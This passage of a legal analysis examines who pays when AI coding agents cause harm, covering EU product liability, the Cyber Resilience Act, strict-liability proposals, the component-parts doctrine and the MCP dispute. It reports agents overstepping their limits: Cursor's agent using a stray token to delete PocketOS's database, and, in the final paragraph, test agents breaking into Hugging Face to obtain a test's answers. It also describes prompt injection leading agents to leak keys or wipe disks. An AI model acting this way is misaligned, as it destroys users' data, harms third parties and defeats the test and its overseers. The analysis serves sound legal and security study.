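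The vendor has control if it connects the model to its product or consents to someone else doing so (Article 4(5)). Anysphere does this when it offers Claude in Cursor's own menu. A vendor may not have control if its product accepts whatever API key the user pastes in, because a manufacturer doesn't consent merely by making a connection technically possible or by recommending certain brands (recital 18). Cortex, whose customers bring their own keys, could use that recital to avoid liability for a defective model, though not for defects in its own code. A customer might then claim directly against the model provider, which recital 36 allows if the component is itself a product.

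A model provider's lawyers could still find two gaps in the wording. First, Article 4(15) mentions "a provider of a related service" separately from the manufacturer of a component, but Article 8(1)(b) makes only the component's manufacturer liable. Second, recital 13 names providers of AI systems as manufacturers, but the EU's AI Act distinguishes general-purpose models from systems.

Neither argument looks strong. Recital 17 states that lawmakers meant to extend liability without fault to related services, and the German bill makes component makers liable and defines components to include such services. Recital 13 covers software developers in general, with AI systems as one example, and includes software accessed through the cloud. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled, but the better reading is that the provider of a defective model can be liable alongside the vendor that built it into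 its product. Lena could then claim the whole loss from either company.

She would still have to show that the model was defective and made the agent defective. Even then, the model provider would escape liability under Article 11(1)(f) if it proved that the agent's defect was attributable to the agent's design, or to instructions that the agent's manufacturer gave the provider.

If the vendor gave the model a tool that erases files permanently, with no confirmation and no protected folders, the provider would have a good case that this design made the agent unsafe. The defence would be harder to use if Lena had told the agent to leave the photographs alone and the model generated the deletion command anyway. The provider could still argue that a sensible design would have stopped the command before it ran. The vendor's system prompt probably counts as "design" too, because the vendor sends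 it to the model as part of the product, not to the provider as a specification for building the model.

### Other defences

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. Vendors of agents will rarely be able to use this defence, because it doesn't apply if the defect comes from software, an update, a missing safety update or a related service within the manufacturer's control (Article 11(2)). A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. If the model provider releases a new version in March and the agent starts deleting the wrong files, the vendor can't defend itself by showing that the agent worked in January.

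Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered given the state of scientific and technical knowledge (Article 11(1)(e)). The test is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the vendor knew. By 2026, prompt injection and accidental deletion were familiar problems, so the defence could apply only to a new kind of failure. Wagner knows of no German case in 40 years in which a manufacturer used the defence successfully, and Finland doesn't allow it at all.

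If a web page tricks a defective agent into wiping a disk, the vendor can't reduce what it owes the victim by blaming the attacker. Article 13(1) bars such a reduction when a third party contributed to the harm, and recital 55 gives the example of someone exploiting a security vulnerability. The claimant must still prove that the agent was defective. A court could decide that an agent with strong protection against prompt injection was as safe as people are entitled to expect, even though one attack got through.

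A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's fault contributed to the damage (Article 13(2)). The directive gives the example of a user who negligently fails to install an update. Lena's vendor would probably point to her missing backup, and it would have a stronger argument if she had switched off the permission checks. But if the vendor should have foreseen her carelessness, that could help her show that the product was defective. A judge would have to decide whether leaving the checks off was a predictable lapse or a risk she knowingly took.

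**Contract terms.** No contract can limit or exclude a manufacturer's liability to the injured person under the PLD (Article 15). The $100 caps and "as is" clauses in the vendors' consumer terms therefore have no effect on Lena's claim. A clause that required her to indemnify the vendor for the same loss should fail too, since it would make her return the compensation. The caps may still limit other claims, such as one for breach of contract.

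Lena would have three years to sue from the time she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and whom to hold liable (Article 16). Her right to sue normally expires ten years after the product reached the market.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for victims the PLD does not cover. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal and formally did so later that year.

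The proposal would have kept the fault requirement but made fault-based claims easier to prove, including for businesses. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases could have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the AI's harmful output. The disclosure right would probably not have helped PocketOS, because a coding agent is not normally a high-risk system under the AI Act. PocketOS could have used the presumption only if the court considered causation excessively difficult to prove. Wagner thinks the Commission was right to drop the proposal.

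Businesses are left with contract law and 27 national systems of fault-based liability, which the PLD does not affect (Article 2(4)). In Germany, these claims can be stronger than they sound, because the claimant does not always have to prove fault. In a 1968 case about hens that died after a vaccination, the Federal Court of Justice made the vaccine's manufacturer prove that it had not been at fault. Wagner credits the decision with founding German product liability law.

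But the main German provision, section 823(1) of the Civil Code, protects property and other listed rights, not financial interests in general. An appeals court in Karlsruhe held in 1995 that erasing data from a disk could count as damage to the disk. That ruling helps a business if an agent wipes a server the business owns. It helps less if the data was on a cloud host's equipment, as PocketOS's was. French law has no comparable list of protected rights, so a French business could more easily claim for a purely financial loss if it proved fault and a direct causal link.

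German law offers another route in section 823(2), which makes a person liable for culpably breaking a law intended to protect the victim. A business that lost data because of an insecure agent could sue under it if the vendor had broken a security rule meant to protect such businesses.

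## The vendor secures the product: the EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), or CRA, is the most obvious candidate for such a rule. It sets security duties for hardware and software supplied in the EU. Because it is a regulation, it applies to vendors directly, even if a member state delays passing its own law. Public authorities enforce it. It gives victims no right to compensation, although a breach of the Act can help someone who sues under the PLD or national law.

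The CRA's definitions leave room for argument about agents. The European Commission published its *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) as a draft in March and in final form, as C(2026) 5252, on 27 July. Only the Court of Justice can interpret the CRA authoritatively, but Jones Day (2026) notes that the authorities will probably use the guidance to interpret it consistently.

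### Installed agents and their manufacturers

The CRA applies to "products with digital elements". These are hardware or software products whose intended or reasonably foreseeable use includes a data connection to a device or network, together with some of the online processing behind them. An agent that sends text to a model over the internet has such a connection.

The software must also run on the user's side. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that, under the final guidance, browser extensions and apps installed on a phone are products with digital elements. A web application used only through a browser is not, unless it supports a function of another product that the CRA covers.

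The CRA will therefore nearly always cover agents that can run commands on the user's computer, because software on that computer has to run them. It covers both Cursor and Claude Code. It probably doesn't cover an agent that runs entirely on the vendor's servers and that customers use through a website, even if the agent can delete everything in a connected cloud account. The PLD doesn't distinguish between local and server-based agents.

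The manufacturer is whoever markets the product under its own name or trademark, however little of the code it wrote. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that a company which assembles bought-in components into a new product is the manufacturer of the whole product. CMS, another law firm, considers a business a manufacturer if it builds an AI model into a product it sells under its own name, whether it reaches the model through a commercial API or downloads an open one. Anysphere is therefore responsible for Cursor's security under the CRA even when Cursor uses Claude as its model. A customer who only uses Cursor has no duties under the CRA.

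### The vendor's duties

The main duties are in Articles 13 and 14 and Annex I. The CRA doesn't mention coding agents, so the right-hand column below is an interpretation.

| Duty | What it could mean for an agent |
|---|---|
| Assess the cybersecurity risks and keep the assessment current | Consider hostile web pages, stolen keys and malicious add-ons before release |
| Supply the product with secure default settings | Switch on the sandbox and approval prompts, and let the user decide whether to loosen them |
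| Limit the attack surface, meaning the points at which an attacker could get in | Leave unneeded tools, open ports and stored keys out of the agent's reach |
| Check components from other companies | Test how the model and any borrowed code behave inside this product |
| Fix vulnerabilities throughout the support period | Supply security updates, normally for at least five years |
| Report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | Send a first warning within 24 hours |

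A manufacturer must provide secure defaults unless it agrees otherwise with a business customer for a tailor-made product. A standard subscription sold to thousands of firms isn't tailor-made, so its vendor can't use this exception.

A commercial vendor would have trouble defending OpenClaw's May 2026 default of running commands without approval. But the CRA doesn't specifically require a sandbox or an approval prompt. The vendor chooses its measures based on its risk assessment, and it could argue that other controls made the default secure enough.

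According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the support period must last at least five years unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Model providers often retire a model much sooner, so a vendor may have to move its agent to a new model several times during the support period and test its security again each time.

For most products, the manufacturer carries out the conformity assessment itself and then adds the CE marking. A coding agent probably belongs in this default category. Web browsers are on the CRA's list of "important" products, which face stricter assessment, so an AI browser such as Perplexity's Comet may need an outside assessor. A browser maker can avoid that by following a harmonised standard, a technical standard that the EU has recognised for the purpose. None was available for any product by 27 July 2026, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's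 *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026).

### Reporting since September 2026

The reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026, and it includes products that were already on the market. A manufacturer must report two kinds of event: a vulnerability in its product that an attacker is actively exploiting, and a severe incident that affects the product's security. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives these deadlines:

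- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the event;
- a fuller notification, with an initial assessment, within 72 hours of becoming aware;
- a final report, due within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available for a vulnerability, or within a month of the 72-hour notification for an incident.

The manufacturer files the report once, through an online platform that passes it to ENISA and the relevant national response teams. It must also tell affected users, but may limit the technical detail if publishing it would help attackers.

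The reporting deadline runs from when the manufacturer becomes "aware", meaning reasonably certain that the exploitation or incident is real. A rumour on social media isn't enough, but the manufacturer has to investigate promptly. The platform doesn't record when the manufacturer became aware, so a vendor needs its own record in case an authority later asks why it waited. Addleshaw Goddard adds that the duty to report continues after the support period ends. The duty doesn't cover exploitation that the manufacturer already knew about before 11 September.

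Most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027, but a product that reached the market before then is exempt from them until someone substantially modifies it. Under the Commission's draft, software reaches the market when the manufacturer first supplies it, and an ordinary update doesn't change that date. Someone who downloads an agent in 2028 could therefore get a product whose default settings the CRA doesn't yet regulate.

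Vendors that change their products often may lose the exemption quickly. A modification is substantial if it affects the product's compliance with the security requirements or changes its intended purpose. One example in the draft guidance is a dashboard that at first only displays data from machines and later can also adjust and restart them. A code editor that gains the ability to run commands changes in much the same way. But the Cybersecurity Coalition (2026), an industry group, reports that under the final guidance only the modified part of an older product has to comply. The vendor might have to secure the new command tool but could leave an old weakness elsewhere in the editor unfixed.

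### When the model is part of the product

The CRA treats some online processing as part of the product, so a manufacturer can't avoid its duties by moving a function from the user's device to a server. The term for this is "remote data processing". SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), by a security consultancy, draws three conditions from paragraphs 178 to 202 of the final guidance:

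1. The processing takes place at a distance.
2. Without it, the product could not perform one of its functions.
3. The manufacturer designed and developed the software, or had someone do so under its responsibility.

The March draft has the same test in paragraphs 168 to 186. If a service meets the second condition but not the third, the manufacturer should treat it like a component from another company. In the draft, "under its responsibility" covers only software that a supplier builds solely for the manufacturer and that the manufacturer then owns. Licensing a standard service, even a slightly modified one, is not enough. It makes no difference who runs the servers.

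A model behind an API meets the first two conditions, since the agent can't choose a command without it. The third depends on who made the model. Anysphere licenses Claude for use in Cursor, but Anthropic developed both Claude and Claude Code. The CRA therefore seems to treat the same model differently in different products:

| Set-up | Likely status of the model | Who must deal with its risks under the CRA |
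|---|---|---|
| Claude Code running Claude | Part of the product | Anthropic |
| Cursor running Anysphere's own Composer | Part of the product | Anysphere |
| Cursor running Claude through the API | Treated like a component | Anysphere, by checking it and building controls around it |
| A vendor's agent built on Anthropic's developer kit | Like a component of the vendor's agent, but part of Anthropic's kit | The vendor for its agent, Anthropic for the kit |

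This is an inference, because none of the draft's use cases involves an AI model, and the summaries of the final guidance by SCHUTZWERK, Addleshaw Goddard and Orrick don't mention one either. Two of the draft's examples are close. In one, an e-reader stores books with an outside company that sells the same service to anyone, and the Commission treats the service like a component. In the other, an industrial robot sends camera images to a service developed by the robot's manufacturer. The service works out where a part is and sends back commands, and it belongs to the product. Claude Code similarly sends text to Anthropic's model and gets tool calls back.

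A model provider might object that the CRA defines software as computer code, while a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are data. The objection looks weak for a model behind an API, because the provider's code has to run the model and return its output.

The fourth row of the table depends on the kit being a commercial product, even if developers can download it for free. The draft gives the example of a free, open-source VPN app whose publisher sells access to extra servers through it, and treats the app as commercial. A free kit through which a company sells access to its models looks much the same.

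Under recital 12, the CRA doesn't cover cloud services designed and developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility. So if Anthropic only gives Cursor API access, it probably has no CRA duties for the model in that role. When the model comes from another company, the CRA requires the vendor to make the agent secure. Cloud providers have separate security duties under the EU's NIS 2 Directive.

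### Checking a model as a component

The vendor has to work out what its product needs from the component, then verify that the component provides it. The Commission's draft mentions technical documents, security certificates and, where appropriate, the vendor's own tests. Some of this evidence is of limited use for a model. An ISO 27001 certificate, for example, would show that the provider has a recognised system for managing information security, but not how often its model follows an instruction hidden in an email. The vendor would need to test that inside its own agent.

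The vendor must also build protection into the product. In one of the draft's examples, intruders could break into a back-end system and use it to send malicious commands. The manufacturer doesn't have to reorganise the back end, but its product might have to authenticate commands and raise an alert when something looks abnormal. For an agent, authentication alone would not help much against prompt injection, because the resulting commands come through the genuine connection to the model. The product would also need to check what a command would do before running it.

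CMS warns that a provider's update can change a product's security assumptions overnight. Under the draft, a major change to an outside cloud service doesn't count as a substantial modification of the product that uses it, but the manufacturer may still have to revise its risk assessment, add controls or find another supplier. The Commission encourages manufacturers to have their suppliers tell them about changes, and suggests writing security guarantees into service contracts. A two-person vendor on a model provider's standard terms probably can't negotiate these commitments, though a large customer may be able to.

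According to the Commission, the CRA requires a manufacturer to make its whole product secure, but building in free software doesn't make the manufacturer responsible for that component's separate compliance. CMS describes the CRA too broadly when it writes that the manufacturer is liable for third-party components as for its own software.

### Residual risk and disclaimers

The Commission accepts that some risk will remain after a manufacturer has taken precautions. According to SCHUTZWERK's account of paragraphs 156 to 163 of the final guidance, the manufacturer must judge the remaining risk against the level of security appropriate to the product's intended and reasonably foreseeable use. Cost, commercial strategy and the company's appetite for risk can't justify accepting that risk on their own.

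This is stricter than Learned Hand's formula for negligence. A vendor that rejected a sandbox because it would slow down sales might have a defence to a negligence claim if accidents were rare, but cost alone would not excuse that choice under the CRA. The word "appropriate" still leaves room for judgement, and a low risk needs less protection than a high one.

A vague disclaimer doesn't fix a design problem either. SCHUTZWERK gives the example of a control system whose manual tells customers to operate it only in trusted networks. That instruction can't replace authentication on the control interface. By the same reasoning, a clause that makes the user assume all the risks of automatic execution would not make an insecure agent compliant.

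A vendor can limit what its product is for. For example, it might supply an agent only for use inside a disposable virtual machine that holds no real passwords, and design the installer for that use. But if its advertisements show people connecting the agent to their email and bank accounts, the vendor can reasonably foresee that use and must secure the product for it. If ordinary safeguards can't reduce a risk enough, the vendor may have to remove a feature. If an agent reads strangers' emails, holds the user's keys and runs commands unattended, the vendor might have to remove one of those abilities.

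### Prompt injection as a vulnerability

The CRA defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. Read literally, this definition covers an agent's tendency to obey instructions planted in a web page. "Susceptibility" fits particularly well, because the model may be working as designed and still be easy to mislead.

Annex I requires products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. A vendor could object that, on the broadest reading, no company could launch an agent in the EU after December 2027, because every current language model is open to prompt injection to some degree. Lawmakers are unlikely to have intended that.

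The wording allows a narrower reading. An "exploitable" vulnerability is one that an adversary could effectively use under practical operating conditions, and the requirement depends on the product's risk assessment. Models' tendency to follow planted text could then be a risk that the vendor must reduce, while a working attack on a particular agent would be an exploitable vulnerability. For example, a sentence in an email might make an agent send the user's access keys to an outside address, but the same sentence may be harmless if a sandbox blocks unknown addresses. CMS supports this reading when it writes that, with commercial models, the vulnerability usually lies in how a company integrates the model rather than in the model itself.

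Vendors have to report a vulnerability only if a malicious actor has exploited it. SCHUTZWERK, citing Germany's federal cybersecurity agency (BSI), says a published exploit doesn't have to be reported unless exploitation has been observed. A researcher who tricks their own copy of an agent therefore doesn't trigger the 24-hour deadline. If criminals use the same trick to steal customers' keys, the vendor should report the vulnerability once it is reasonably certain of what happened.

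Suppose two agents use the same model, and attackers have exploited a weakness in it through only one of them. Addleshaw Goddard explains that a manufacturer must report a flaw in a third-party component only if attackers have exploited it in that manufacturer's own product. The second vendor must still deal with the flaw, and must tell the component's maintainer unless it can confirm that the maintainer already knows. It is less clear how many reports the first vendor must file if attackers keep rewording the same attack. Until the authorities settle this, the cautious course is to report the first confirmed attack and add later variants to that report.

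If a commercial vendor adopted OpenClaw's policy of closing most prompt injection reports, it could miss an attack it was legally required to report, because the CRA's definition doesn't require a bypass of an access control or sandbox.

The CRA is harder to apply to accidents without an attacker. If an agent in the EU deleted a customer's database, as Cursor's did at PocketOS, nobody would have exploited a vulnerability. The vendor might still have to report the deletion as a severe incident, which doesn't require an attacker, if it affected the product's ability to protect important data or functions. The case for reporting would be strong if the agent got past a guardrail that should have stopped it. But if the security controls worked as designed and the model chose a bad command, the vendor could argue that the deletion was a failure of quality, not security.

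### Free agents and their stewards

Suppose a programmer publishes a free AI agent like OpenClaw, with public code and an open licence. The CRA, like the PLD, exempts free software supplied outside a commercial activity, so the programmer has no duties under the CRA. According to the Commission's draft, this holds even if users make voluntary donations or a company pays for a new feature that becomes part of the public code.

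A programmer who charges for the agent would become a manufacturer, and one who uses it to sell other services could too. The draft gives the example of a free marketplace app through which people buy goods. A free agent with a shop for paid skills could fall into the same category.

If a non-profit foundation takes over the project, its agent stays outside the manufacturer rules as long as the foundation spends all its earnings, after costs, on non-profit goals. But the foundation may become an "open-source software steward", a legal person that gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial activities. It is debatable whether a personal assistant is intended for commercial activities. The foundation could argue that it makes the agent for individuals, but that would be less convincing if companies regularly built paid services on the code and helped to fund it.

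A steward's duties under Article 24 are light. It needs a documented cybersecurity policy and must cooperate with the authorities. Its reporting duties depend on what it does for the project:

- A foundation that only manages the brand, organises events or collects donations has no duty to report.
- One that also provides the infrastructure for developing the software must report severe incidents affecting it.
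- One that supplies engineers must also report actively exploited vulnerabilities that it learns about.

None of this requires the foundation to give the free agent secure default settings. Most projects don't even have a steward, according to an open-source working group on the CRA cited in heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act*. The Cybersecurity Coalition complains that the final guidance still doesn't make clear whether incidental support makes an organisation a steward.

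A company that sells an installable edition of the free agent is a manufacturer and has all the duties of one. It must check the free code as a component and may have to change the defaults before selling its edition. If the company also gives away a community edition, the Commission treats that as a separate product, for which the company is at most a steward.

The CRA may not apply to a company that only hosts the agent. If customers send the agent orders through Telegram and everything runs on the company's servers, the company has supplied no software for them to operate. The company could still be liable for defects under the PLD, which covers cloud software. If it also gives customers an app, the app is a product under the CRA, and server software the company developed for the app may count as remote data processing.

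### Fines and enforcement

The largest fines are €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. They apply to breaches of the essential security requirements and of a manufacturer's main duties, including reporting. Authorities can also require a company to fix a product, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

Authorities can't use these powers yet. Under Article 71, the reporting duty and the rules on assessment bodies apply early, but the article on fines applies only from 11 December 2027, along with the rest of the Act. A vendor that misses a reporting deadline before then appears to face no fine under the CRA itself. Even after that date, authorities can't fine microenterprises and small enterprises for missing the 24-hour deadline, or fine stewards for any breach (Article 64(10)). Many thin agent products come from companies small enough to qualify for the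 exemption from fines over the 24-hour deadline.

Consumer organisations can bring representative actions over breaches of the Act that harm consumers collectively (Article 65). A court could order the vendor to stop the breach, but it could award consumers compensation only if another law entitled them to it.

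## The model provider pays: the argument from the common component

Under the CRA, a company that only sells API access to its model probably has no duties for the agent a vendor builds on it. The argument for making that company pay anyway starts from the fact that many agent products rely on the same few frontier models for reasoning. A weakness in one model, or a repair to it, therefore affects every product that uses it.

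In the PocketOS incident, the agent found a token in an unrelated file and used it for something nobody had requested. If Anthropic trained Claude to ask before using any credential it had found rather than been given, the change would protect Cursor's customers, people who run OpenClaw on Claude, and users of Claude Code. If each vendor had to write its own check instead, many small vendors would never write one.

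The provider also tests the model before release and knows what it changed between versions. It can usually pay a judgment that would bankrupt a two-person vendor. Anat Lior told Axios that frontier labs are often best positioned to bear primary responsibility, although companies that host and deploy models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

A 2026 forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, goes further and proposes that whoever runs a model should be liable for its actions as if they had acted themselves. Anthropic would be liable for Claude even on hardware rented from Google, and someone who runs DeepSeek at home would be liable for DeepSeek. For OpenClaw, liability would depend on which model the user had picked. Anthropic would be liable if the user had chosen Claude, but a user who ran an open model on the same laptop, with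 the same permissions, would be solely liable.

### Gabriel Weil's case for strict liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil has argued that developers should pay even when they were careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares developing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. American law already imposes strict liability for some such activities, which it calls "abnormally dangerous".

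Weil thinks courts judge negligence too narrowly. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court considers whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or a smaller car would have been enough. He expects courts to similarly check whether AI developers ran the standard tests, not whether they should have released the model at all. But nobody yet knows how to make a powerful model reliably safe, so a developer could follow every established practice, release something dangerous and owe nothing for the harm it causes.

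A developer that had to pay for all the harm would have a reason to use what it knows about its own model. It might delay a release or look for safety measures that no regulator had thought to require. Weil (2024) adds in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that strict liability is easier for courts to apply, because they don't have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field. A commenter on the forum post also argues that, under negligence, a company that studies its model's risks creates evidence that a claimant can use against it, so it may prefer not to study them.

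Weil answers the objection that strict liability would slow innovation by arguing that it would do so only where the expected harm approached the benefits. If AI brings wider benefits that developers can't charge for, he would rather have governments subsidise those directly than let developers make others bear the cost of their accidents.

Weil would also change punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. Some catastrophes would be too costly for any company to pay for, so he wants courts to charge for the risk when a smaller accident reveals it. In his example, an AI system deceives or coerces 100 people into joining a drug trial, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. If deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected cost was $2 billion, so each victim would receive another $20 million. He concedes that current law generally requires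 malice or recklessness for punitive damages and that courts dislike awards many times larger than the compensation.

His main concern is catastrophe, and the argument is harder to apply to a deleted database. The American Law Institute's *Restatement* on physical and emotional harm calls an activity abnormally dangerous if it creates a highly significant and foreseeable risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. Lost data may not count as physical harm. Reasonable care would also have prevented the PocketOS deletion, since a narrower token or a confirmation step would have been enough.

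Weil could answer that training frontier models is not in common usage because only a few companies do it. But the *Restatement*'s commentary treats power lines as common, even though only a utility runs them, because they are everywhere and most people are connected to them. A model that millions of people use at work looks rather similar.

Weil's argument is more persuasive when an agent breaks into a stranger's systems, since the stranger gets no benefit from the agent and had no say in its settings. After such a break-in, Porcaro (2026) called advanced AI "ultrahazardous", the older legal term for "abnormally dangerous", in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*.

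Insurance is another difficulty. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) warn in *Law at the Speed of AI* that strict liability could deter people from using agents if there is no practical way to manage and insure the exposure. They are writing about the company that deploys an agent, but a model provider would be harder to insure, because its insurer would have to price the risk created by thousands of vendors' settings. Weil's answer is to make insurance compulsory and scale it to a model's dangerous capabilities, so that a developer that can't get insurance or raise enough capital to cover itself can't deploy the model.

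### The component-parts doctrine

American product liability law already has a rule for companies whose products go into other companies' products. Under section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a component's supplier is liable for harm caused by the finished product in either of these situations:

- The component was itself defective, and that defect caused the harm.
- The supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

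Otherwise the supplier of a sound component is not liable for what someone else builds with it.

Whether a component supplier is liable can matter a lot to victims when the product's maker can't pay. Vitek made jaw implants with Teflon from DuPont, and went bankrupt after the implants broke down inside patients. Patients then sued DuPont, which had the money to pay. In *In re TMJ Implants* (1996), a federal appeals court ruled for DuPont, because Teflon had many safe uses and DuPont had not designed the implants. Even so, the cost of defending such cases led some suppliers to stop selling materials to implant makers, and Congress passed a law in 1998 to protect suppliers. Model providers that had to pay for every vendor's mistakes might similarly refuse to serve small vendors, or demand a say in how vendors build their products.

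The *Restatement*'s commentary explains that a supplier would otherwise have to become expert in products it did not help develop. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) similarly argues that an AI model's original developer has "little to no visibility or control" over how others use it.

The Coalition's description is only partly true of a model behind an API. DuPont had no further part in what Vitek did with its Teflon after delivery, but every turn of the agent loop passes through the provider's servers. An automated filter could detect that an agent was about to delete a cloud volume. It might still be unable to distinguish live data from test data, and the provider may have promised business customers not to inspect their conversations. The description is accurate for an open model that a vendor has downloaded and runs on its own servers.

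### A model tuned to run commands

A model provider will argue that its model only produces text and, like Teflon, has thousands of harmless uses. The comparison is less convincing if the provider trained the model to call tools and advertises it for long, unattended coding jobs, because running commands is then one of the uses the model was designed for.

The claimant still has to show that the model was defective. A court that follows the *Restatement* would normally require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative, such as a different training method. Suppose the provider's tests showed that one version used stray keys in 4% of trials and another in 1%, and the provider released the first because the second asked too many questions. A jury could find that choice unreasonable. Without such evidence, a claimant who points to one bad command has shown that the model makes mistakes,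 but not that it was defective.

Prompt injection raises a similar problem because no current model is immune to it. A claimant would have a stronger case by showing that a particular model was much worse at resisting planted instructions than it could feasibly have been.

If the model was defective, the vendor's failure to add a safeguard would not necessarily protect the provider from liability. A company that sells a model for unattended work can foresee that some vendors will give it too much access.

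Substantial participation depends on what the provider did for the particular product. The *Restatement*'s commentary gives the examples of a supplier that designs a component specifically for the finished product and one that helps change the product to fit the component. Technical advice alone is not enough, and neither is making a component to the buyer's specification. Publishing an API and a guide for all developers would therefore probably not count. If Anthropic's engineers tuned a version of Claude for Cursor's tools and helped decide which commands could run without approval, a court could well find substantial participation.

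Anthropic's developer kit falls between these cases. If its permission-checking code failed to enforce a vendor's rule against deletion, the kit would be a defective component. But if the vendor had approved every command in advance, a claimant would struggle to blame Anthropic for that choice.

Nothing in Crane's account suggests that Anthropic helped design Cursor's guardrails. A product liability claim against Anthropic would therefore probably depend on proving a defect in Claude, and the economic loss rule could defeat the claim even if a defect were proved. The EU's Product Liability Directive has no separate rule for a supplier that helped integrate its component into the product.

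### The dispute over the Model Context Protocol

The argument for an upstream fix has already led to a dispute over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic created for connecting agents to tools and data. The application that contains the agent can use MCP to start a connector program on the user's machine. An attacker who can influence which program the application starts may be able to run commands on that machine.

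In 2025 and 2026, the security company OX Security asked Anthropic to change how MCP starts these programs. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes the problem as an architectural decision rather than an ordinary coding error. By its count, the flaw affects more than 150 million downloads of the MCP software kits for Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust, and exposes up to 200,000 servers to complete takeover.

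These figures measure possible exposure, not successful attacks. Download counts also overstate the number of users, since automated systems often download the same package each time they build a program. OX sells security products and promoted its findings with a webinar, so it had a commercial interest in a dramatic estimate.

The repairs are better evidence. According to SecurityWeek, OX's reports to the makers of affected software led to more than 30 accepted disclosures and more than ten patches for high-severity or critical vulnerabilities. OX argues that Anthropic should fix the design itself, because the current design "places the entire burden of security on the downstream developer". If Anthropic did, developers who had never heard of the problem would get the protection with their next update.

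Anthropic reportedly replied that the behaviour was expected and that developers were responsible for checking the input. There is a good technical case for that view. This part of MCP is meant to start programs, and most programming languages let developers do the same. The application's developer knows whether the command came from the machine's owner or from a stranger on the internet, but the kit usually lacks that information. Under MCP's security guidance, developers who offer one-click installation should show users the exact command and get their approval before running it.

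That defence would be enough if only a few developers had made the mistake, but more than 30 reports trace back to the same design. That makes misuse by developers look foreseeable, and a manufacturer generally has to design for foreseeable misuse. Under the component-parts doctrine, a claimant could propose a kit that starts only programs on an approved list unless the developer deliberately switches the restriction off. Anthropic could answer that this would break many legitimate connectors, and that developers in a hurry would switch the restriction off anyway.

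A change to MCP would also take time to reach users, since each developer has to install the new version. A provider that changes a model behind an API can move every customer to the new version itself. But a restriction in MCP's code would work the same way every time, whereas further training only makes a model less likely to generate a bad command. Anthropic may no longer be able to order such a change on its own, because it donated MCP to a fund under the Linux Foundation in December 2025.

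### The New York and Rhode Island bills

Two state bills, neither of which has become law, would make developers liable no matter how much care they took. Both would apply when an AI system does something that would be negligence, an intentional wrong or a crime if an adult did it.

| | New York A8833 | Rhode Island H8052 |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a developer | Whoever first trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a computing cost above $100 million | Anyone who trains an AI model or fine-tunes an existing one |
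| Who can claim | Injured people who were not using the model | Anyone injured |
| When the user's or vendor's conduct rules out the claim | Either intended what the AI did or could reasonably have anticipated it | Either intended what the AI did or caused it by negligence |
| What the developer's defences block | Strict liability only | All liability, including for negligence |
| Latest recorded step | In committee, 7 January 2026 | Held for further study, 26 March 2026 |

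Alex Bores introduced the *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) in the New York State Assembly in June 2025. BillTrack50 shows no progress beyond committee, and the bill will lapse when the legislative term ends this month. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026) followed a 2025 Rhode Island bill. Senator Victoria Gu, a sponsor of the 2025 Rhode Island bill, said in a statement that it dealt with accidents in which an AI system does something harmful that its user never intended (What's Up Newp, 2025).

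In practice, both bills would make the model's developer a backstop, helping victims most when everyone downstream had been careful. They expressly take account of any intermediary that "scaffolded" the model, meaning a company that built software around it, such as the vendor of a thin agent product. Suppose one of the rental firms sued Anthropic over the PocketOS deletion. Under the New York bill, Anthropic would point to the earlier Cursor failures that Crane lists and argue that Anysphere could have anticipated this one. Under the Rhode Island bill, it would argue that Anysphere's weak guardrails or PocketOS's stray token amounted to negligence. If either argument succeeded, the firm would lose its strict liability claim against Anthropic.

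The developer would also have two defences under either bill. It could prove that the model met the standard of care for a human doing the same job, or that the harm came from a "capabilities failure", in which the model performed worse than expected but did nothing that would be wrongful in a human. Failing to finish a backup might qualify, but deleting a live database on a guess probably would not, since a human administrator who did that would be negligent.

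Either defence in the Rhode Island bill would also block claims under existing law. A developer that had tested its model carelessly could defeat a negligence claim by proving that the model had behaved as well as a careful human. The bill could therefore leave some victims worse off than they are now.

Gilrein (2026), writing for the trade group TechNet, called the Rhode Island bill unprecedented and its defences unworkable. His objection about open models is serious. A developer that publishes a model can't supervise the people who download it, and the bill would hold the developer liable when those people were careful and something still went wrong. He also argued that strict liability removes the incentive to invest in safety. That argument is less convincing, because a company that pays for every accident still saves money by preventing the ones it can prevent cheaply.

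### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. California says about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to obtain the answers to a cybersecurity test.

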